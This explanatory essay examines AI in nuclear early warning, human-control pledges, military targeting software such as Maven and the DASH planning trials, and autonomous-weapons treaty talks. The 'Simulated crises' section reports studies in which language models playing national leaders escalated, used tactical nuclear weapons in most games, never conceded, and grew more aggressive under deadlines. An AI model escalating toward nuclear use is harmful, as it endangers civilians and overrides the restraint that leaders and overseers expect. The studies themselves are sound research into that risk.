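Nuclear states have shown interest in using AI to interpret warning data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning are now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast data streams. Messmer argues that AI in early warning could recognise patterns faster than people and give leaders longer to think and to de-escalate. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, adds that software has no fear or anger to distort its assessment.

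Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time. Even a very accurate system can make rare mistakes at unpredictable times. It may fail on inputs that would not fool a person, and its reasoning may be too opaque to follow quickly. Since one false alarm could start a nuclear war, people would have to check the system's output, which might use up all the time it saved.

Blair's timeline gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. AI can't help a satellite detect a rocket before it lifts off, or a radar detect one beyond its range. It can also do little to shorten the five minutes spent getting people on the phone. The best target is the three minutes that the warning teams take to assess the first signals. If AI reduced those to nothing, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, but a three-minute check of the AI's output would cancel the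 gain.

This only partly supports Amoroso and colleagues, because warnings need checking with or without AI. The radars would report between minutes 10 and 15 anyway, and staff could check the software while the president was being briefed. AI adds time only where people must work out why it raised the alarm.

Alternatively, nobody may check the machine's conclusions at all. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that staff will hardly be able to verify them in the time available and "can only believe what the machine delivers". The president might then get three more minutes to consider a claim that nobody had tested. People already tend to defer to machines, and Kania suggests that an officer in Petrov's position today might be less willing to question one.

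Testing such a system in advance is also difficult. Messmer and Rautenbach point to the shortage of real data from nuclear crises, and Rautenbach expects developers to rely heavily on simulations. Even the false-alarm rate is hard to establish. Operators would need about 30 years without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system averages fewer than one every ten years. They could speed this up by replaying old sensor recordings, but those come overwhelmingly from peacetime.

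AI seems more promising as a check on the existing system than as a faster source of alarms. Software could detect that two command centres were showing different attacks, as in 1980, or compare a radar track with civil flight plans. It could also apply one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. His other reason was that the warning system was too new to trust, which the system itself is poorly suited to assess.

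Changes in policy could gain far more time than any software. Brown and Lewis propose that the president tell the military to plan to retaliate days after an attack, using submarines that would survive it. Rautenbach also suggests moving away from launch on warning, or making silo missiles slower to fire. The Obama administration rejected slowing the missiles down in its 2010 nuclear review because it feared that in a crisis each side would rush to make its missiles ready again, and might attack before the other had finished. That objection has some force, but much less against planning to wait. A harder problem for Brown and Lewis's proposal is that an attack might kill the president or cut communications with the submarines, so waiting is safe only if someone with authority can still give the order.

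### Pledges of human control

No nuclear-armed state openly proposes letting a computer decide whether to launch. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe an apparent international consensus against it, but they expect AI to become an increasingly important source of information for the leaders who decide.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their agreement didn't mention the information behind that decision. The United States has gone further since 2022, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. A representative of the Trump administration repeated this commitment in October 2025, according to *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia entry. Read strictly, the commitment covers the warning teams'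 assessment as well as the launch order. But it doesn't specify what information or how much time the human must have, so an officer might satisfy it by passing on an AI's assessment unchecked.

Congress stated as policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order. Cortino and Murphy find no international legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

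On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against it. Some of them had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so they evidently objected to something other than that principle. Klare reported that the American delegation said it feared a broader resolution on military AI would be a step towards centralised global control of the technology.

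The newest statement is vaguer. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

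At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

### Simulated crises

Since no president has had to decide on a launch during an apparent nuclear attack, researchers have used games instead. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

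In an earlier study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five older models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five showed some tendency to escalate but seldom used nuclear weapons. The large difference in nuclear use between the two studies may be due as much to the rules and scenarios as to the models, so neither rate predicts what would happen in a real crisis.

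Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate teams of such players. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on others. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated decisions, which is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for particular leaders.

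The models' behaviour matters because a staff might ask one for advice, and a model that escalates under a deadline would be a poor adviser when time is short. But these results can't show how time pressure would affect a president, because the deadline in Payne's games was a number of turns and a language model doesn't get tired or frightened.

Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 human players, varying whether each side's nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack and whether that side could attack the other's. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to use nuclear weapons immediately, but it encouraged some to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. If real leaders reacted the same way, doubts about the warning and command system could lead them to remove the people who might notice its mistakes.

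Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of the launch decision. The participant plays the president, learns of an incoming attack and has about 15 minutes to choose from a short list of options. In early trials, most participants chose some form of nuclear retaliation. Launching may have been easier because they knew nobody would die and because the exercise presented them with a choice of strikes. The officers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 thought the danger might be real, and they looked for reasons to doubt it. But their job was to assess a warning, while a president would have to decide how to respond to one.

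## Whether humans should be taken out of fast decisions

A president facing an apparent nuclear attack may have too little time to decide well, and an officer working through a long target list may have no real effect on the outcome. Some military writers conclude that people should leave such decisions to machines. Put as a series of steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fast warfare demands more decisions than people can make properly.
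2. The enemy sets the pace, so a side that slows down loses.
3. At that pace, human approval adds delay without improving the decision.
4. Machines decide at least as well as people do under the same conditions.
5. People should therefore set limits beforehand and let machines decide within them.

Hill and Gerras come closest to defending the whole case for taking humans out of fast decisions. In their view, the US military assumes that people and machines working together must outperform either alone, because each has abilities that the other lacks. They reply that a slow human can make a fast system worse, however good that person's judgement is. They call weapons that kill without human intervention "probably inevitable", and add that they take no pleasure in saying so. Someone could accept this prediction and still want to delay or limit such weapons.

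An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, argues for removing people only from certain decisions in which speed determines who wins, starting with cyber defence, and only after thorough testing. Murray and colleagues, writing for the US National Defense University, also want machines to take over tasks held back by human speed, within aims and criteria that people set. But they call it "an unacceptable exchange" to hand over the decision to use force as well.

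### Too many decisions

Hill and Gerras concede that extra help can relieve overloaded operators in some situations, but not in the worst ones, when everyone is overloaded at once. This is plausible for a headquarters under surprise attack. But a command that is planning a campaign can train more reviewers months ahead, and they can work far from the fighting. More staff don't help against a single missile one minute away, because ten people can't divide one decision among themselves to make it faster.

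Sorting decisions by what is at stake can help too. The Cipher Brief proposes separating actions that people can reverse from those they can't. Suppose two officers split 200 decisions an hour, 180 about where to point cameras and 20 about firing weapons. They have 36 seconds for each. If software handles the cameras, they have six minutes for each decision about weapons. The sorting won't be perfect, since moving a camera may matter a great deal if it was the only one watching a school.

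### Who sets the pace

The Cipher Brief's best evidence comes from cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The forecast for 2028 is one minute. A defender who waits for a person to review each repair may lose the network first. A bad repair can also do damage, but engineers can usually undo it.

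In missile defence, the attacker decides when the missiles arrive and how many there are. By contrast, a military planning opening strikes, such as those on Iran, sets its own pace and can check most of its targets in advance.

Mobile missile launchers allow less time for a decision than buildings but more than incoming missiles. The enemy decides when a launcher comes out of hiding, and it may be gone in ten minutes. Because the time available depends on the type of target, an army that must intercept missiles in seconds does not need to approve strikes on buildings as quickly.

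### What a human approval adds

The Cipher Brief argues that software saves little time if a human reviewer repeats its work, and that there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. Its example from outside the military is Microsoft's "digital escorts". ProPublica reported that engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems through these escorts, less skilled workers in the United States who entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them.

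The dilemma leaves out a common third case, in which checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. At Minab, for example, a five-minute search of maps and listings would probably have exposed the error. The digital escorts failed because they lacked the skill to check, which is a reason to hire better reviewers.

The article is right that approval without checking can be worse than none. Take the careful reviewer from an earlier example, who faces 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and refuses 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the sound ones. Suppose also that a review takes ten minutes, and that if the targets are vehicles, one in five drives away in that time. Compared with striking everything at once, the results are:

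| | Wrong strikes avoided | Sound strikes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, careful review | 40 | 10 |
| Vehicles, careful review | 52 | 188 |
| Vehicles, ten-minute wait and automatic approval | 20 | 180 |

For buildings, the command gives up one sound strike for every four wrong ones it avoids, which is an easy choice if the wrong ones kill civilians. For vehicles, it gives up between three and four sound strikes for each wrong one it avoids, which only some commanders would accept. Waiting ten minutes and then approving everything is the worst option, since it loses nine sound strikes for each wrong one avoided, the same ratio of sound to wrong strikes as in the original list.

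A command in that position could remove the approval step or make it a real review. The Cipher Brief accepts either option, suggesting that commands slow the system or narrow its scope until people can review its output, or else admit that the machine decides and design the controls to match. The case for slowing down is much stronger when the targets are buildings.

Admitting that the machine decides would at least make it clearer who is responsible. The Cipher Brief argues that responsibility then lies more with developers, testers and the commanders who set the system's authority. An officer who signs for targets that nobody could have checked in time is mainly there to take the blame. But Murray and colleagues have reason to worry about accountability, because when so many people share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them is held to account.

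Hill and Gerras add that working with software may worsen people's judgement. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers rated job applicants as less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm had selected them. Hiring is very different from bombing, but if the effect carries over, an officer may hesitate less over a name on a computer's list of targets. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine built to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than such an officer. That is possible if its builders give it that aim and it has information about who is in the building.

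### The Air Force's planning trials

The best-known evidence that machines plan as well as people comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas. In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software for choosing the best available weapon against an already identified target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the software gave air battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. One manager said the task took about ten minutes without the software.

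According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be unsound, and a battle manager, who needs only one good option, would have to distinguish it from those.

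Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors in the unsound AI-generated battle plans were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for a cloudy day. Claude expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

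DASH 3, in September 2025, set a broader task. American, Canadian and British operators and the competing software had to produce whole courses of action, for example to reroute aircraft after an attack on their base or to protect a drifting warship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

| | Time needed | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
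|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | Less than a minute | 97% for the best tool |

Henley also describes the software as "up to 90% faster", but gives no scores for the other tools and doesn't explain how the Air Force judged validity. Bad weather entered the simulation only when staff announced its effects manually, so the trial was a limited test of the kind of mistake the software had made in DASH 2.

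Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. They gave people and software about 20 pages of new material, which the people often forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. No tool was ready for operational use, and the task was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

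An experienced staff could therefore probably do better than 48 per cent on familiar problems. But war also produces unfamiliar problems, where software that retains all 20 pages has an advantage. DASH 3 is good evidence that people should let software draft plans.

DASH 3 is much weaker evidence that software should decide whom to attack. A plan can be tactically valid even if the target is the wrong building. At Minab, a tool as good as the winner of DASH 3 could have produced a tactically valid plan for striking a school.

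Later trials have not filled this gap. After a related experiment in May 2026, Ohlund again reported much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of the next DASH, gives no accuracy figures. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be a fairer test of judgement.

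### Maven's early record

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Some accounts wrongly present these figures as results from the war with Iran, which began two years later. The software has had time to improve and may now recognise a tank more reliably than an analyst.

Maven's effect on the accuracy of strikes is a separate question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined American strikes in Somalia before and after US forces introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. The first three rows below are Airwars' figures, taken from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row is derived from them.

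| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The average strike also did more harm, but only about nine of the first 64 strikes harmed civilians, so the difference could be due to chance.

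There are other explanations. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir told the two outlets that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

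The figures do show how harm can grow even when strikes are no less accurate. If software helps a force strike more than twice as often and each strike is no more precise than before, civilian deaths will more than double.

Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends, both of whom died, were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, Maven's detection of a vehicle was accurate, but it gave the commander no information about who was inside.

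### Missiles, targets and wars

The argument for removal fares very differently in the three kinds of decision to which people apply it.

| | Intercepting missiles | Choosing buildings to strike | Going to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many decisions for people? | Yes, in a large attack | Only with too few reviewers | No |
| Does the enemy set the pace? | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Is human approval useless? | Often, with seconds left | Not if reviewers check other sources | No |
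| Do machines decide as well? | Often, in conditions their makers have tested | Unproven | Nobody knows how to test it |

The case for taking humans out of fast decisions is strongest in missile defence, and navies accepted it decades ago when they gave the Phalanx gun an automatic mode. But automatic fire can kill friendly airmen, as it did in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18. When people no longer approve each shot, the limits they set beforehand matter more, including where and when the system may fire, at which kinds of object, and which routes friendly aircraft will use. A crew can also keep the system on manual until they have reason to expect an attack, though this delays their response to a surprise attack by a few seconds.

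The argument for taking humans out of fast decisions fails for buildings, because the enemy rarely forces a quick decision and nobody has shown that machines judge as well as people. Mobile launchers again need a compromise. A commander might approve in advance, as a target, any missile launcher that appears in one stretch of empty desert over the next two hours. The commander has then judged the place, the period and the likely danger to civilians, and the software only has to recognise a launcher. The same permission for a city would be reckless, because a truck there could be carrying almost anything, and a launcher could be parked beside a block of flats.

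Going to war is usually a single decision, and a government can take days or weeks over it. Where it has only minutes, as with nuclear warning, the shortage of time comes partly from its own plans, which it can change. Wars are also too rare and too different from one another to be a useful test of whether a machine chooses well. Machines are more likely to start a war indirectly than by being given the decision. If an automatic air-defence system shoots down a foreign aircraft during a tense peace, the two governments may be fighting before either has decided to. Automatic modes that make sense in wartime therefore need tighter limits before a war.

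### Other ways to cope, and what they cost

Between full removal and a person who signs everything, there are at least six other measures. Most cost some speed, but in different ways.

| Measure | Cost in speed | Existing use |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | None at the time, but people need time to write and update them | Automatic modes of air-defence systems |
| A cap on approvals per person | Lower output, unless the command adds staff | Air traffic control, which limits the flights in a sector |
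| Warnings that block action until someone resolves them | A few minutes for each case with a warning | Commanders could bypass the warnings before the Minab strike |
| Provenance on screen | A few seconds per case | Civilian AI search tools that link claims to sources |
| Independent second review | Twice the staff time, but little delay if both reviewers work at once | The two-person rule for nuclear weapons |
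| A deliberate pause | Each strike happens later, but daily output stays the same | The US Army's "tactical patience" |

A cap on approvals would require fewer people than it might seem. If nobody may approve more than twelve targets an hour, each target gets at least five minutes on average. At the first day's rate in Iran, 42 an hour, five approvers on duty would be busy 70 per cent of the time, which is about the most that operators can handle before their performance drops. Covering three shifts would take about fifteen people. A cap can't ensure that approvers use the five minutes well, but they could no longer say that they didn't have the time.

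Checking a record's provenance adds little delay for an approver with time to spare, but a lot for one who is already near capacity. Suppose that reading the date and origin of a record adds five seconds to an 80-second decision. By the queue arithmetic from earlier, the average time to a decision rises from four minutes to about five for an approver who gets 30 cases an hour, and from 20 minutes to nearly three hours for one who gets 42. In practice, the busier approver would stop reading the dates, so a command that wants people to use better information has to reduce their load first.

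Blocking warnings take longer per case but apply to fewer cases. If 200 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old imagery and each takes five minutes to resolve, ten analysts need an hour and forty minutes. Commanders need a way to override a warning in an emergency, and the system should record who did so and why.

A second reviewer helps only by looking at different evidence from the first. If two reviewers each catch 40 per cent of wrong proposals independently, together they catch 64 per cent. If both consult the same database, together they may catch little more than 40 per cent. When either can refuse a proposal, they also reject more sound ones, about 20 in 900 instead of the 10 a single reviewer would reject.

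Pauses are probably the most underrated measure for fixed targets. A command that waits an hour between approval and launch can still strike a thousand targets a day, because it can work on other targets during the wait. In that hour, a new image may show that a family has moved into the building. The delay has no military downside if the building serves no urgent purpose, but it would make a strike on a launcher that is about to fire pointless.

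Of the six measures, only rules set in advance can work at the speed of missile defence, and they go out of date. The other five suit the slower decisions where human judgement helps most. Armed forces seem to have published no comparison of how many errors each measure catches. The DASH trials would be a good place to make one, since they already time operators and score the results. The organisers would only need to add some wrong targets to the scenario.

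### What governments have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was a chance to open negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

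The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well.

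The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. A group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. So as of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and national policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 remain the most detailed rules.

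A binding treaty would also have left a large gap. Bot Mutiny notes in its summary of the Somalia investigation that the definition in the UN talks covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. Software such as Maven falls outside both that definition and the Pentagon's. States that want to regulate how people use such software, for example by requiring a minimum review time, would have to widen the definition or negotiate separate rules.
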